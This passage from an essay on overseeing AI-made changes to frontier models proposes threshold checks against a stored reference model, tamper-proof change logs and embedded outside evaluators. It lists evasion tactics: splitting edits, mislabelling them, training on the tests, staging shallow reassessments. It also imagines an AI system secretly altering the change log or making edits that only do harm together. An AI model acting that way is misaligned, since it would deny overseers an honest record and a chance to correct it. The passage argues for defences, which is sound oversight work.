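Splitting a large change into small ones does not evade the threshold, because the developer compares the resulting model directly with the reference. Sixty steps of 0.5 per cent end at the same model as one step of 35 per cent. Labelling a harmful edit harmless also gains little, because the class determines only how soon someone reviews the edit, and its effect still appears in the next comparison.

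A thorough scheme has to expect better ways to cheat. One is to train on the tests, so that scores stay flat while behaviour elsewhere gets worse. Fresh tests reduce this risk if they are written by people or systems with no access to the pipeline and kept secret from the agents. Another way to cheat is to hold frequent, superficial "full" reassessments just before each limit, so that the count keeps restarting. The ceiling measured from the original eventually stops this, at change 45 in the example, however many reviews have taken place.

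AI-made changes raise a concern that aviation does not have. A company that misclassifies a change does so for money or convenience, and its engineers leave memos that an investigator can find. An AI system pursuing aims its developers did not intend might instead alter the change log, or make edits that look unrelated and work only in combination. OpenAI's guidelines call for tamper-proof storage of agents' transcripts, for example in accounts where nobody can rewrite a stored file, and the change log needs the same protection. A direct comparison also helps against a deliberate campaign of small edits because it does not depend on recognising any one of them as suspicious, but it fails if the effect appears only in conditions that the tests never reproduce.

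Outsiders need to be able to check all this, but commercial secrecy limits what they can see. McCandlish defended the redactions in METR's assessment by arguing that publishing what drives Anthropic's progress would help others go faster. The argument applies even more strongly to a change log, which would be close to a recipe for the model, so a company can share the log with auditors but can hardly publish it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* announces a plan to embed outside evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. These evaluators could rerun the comparison between the current model and the stored reference. They could then publish the date of the last full reassessment and the share of each limit used since, which would reveal very little about how the company trains its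 models.
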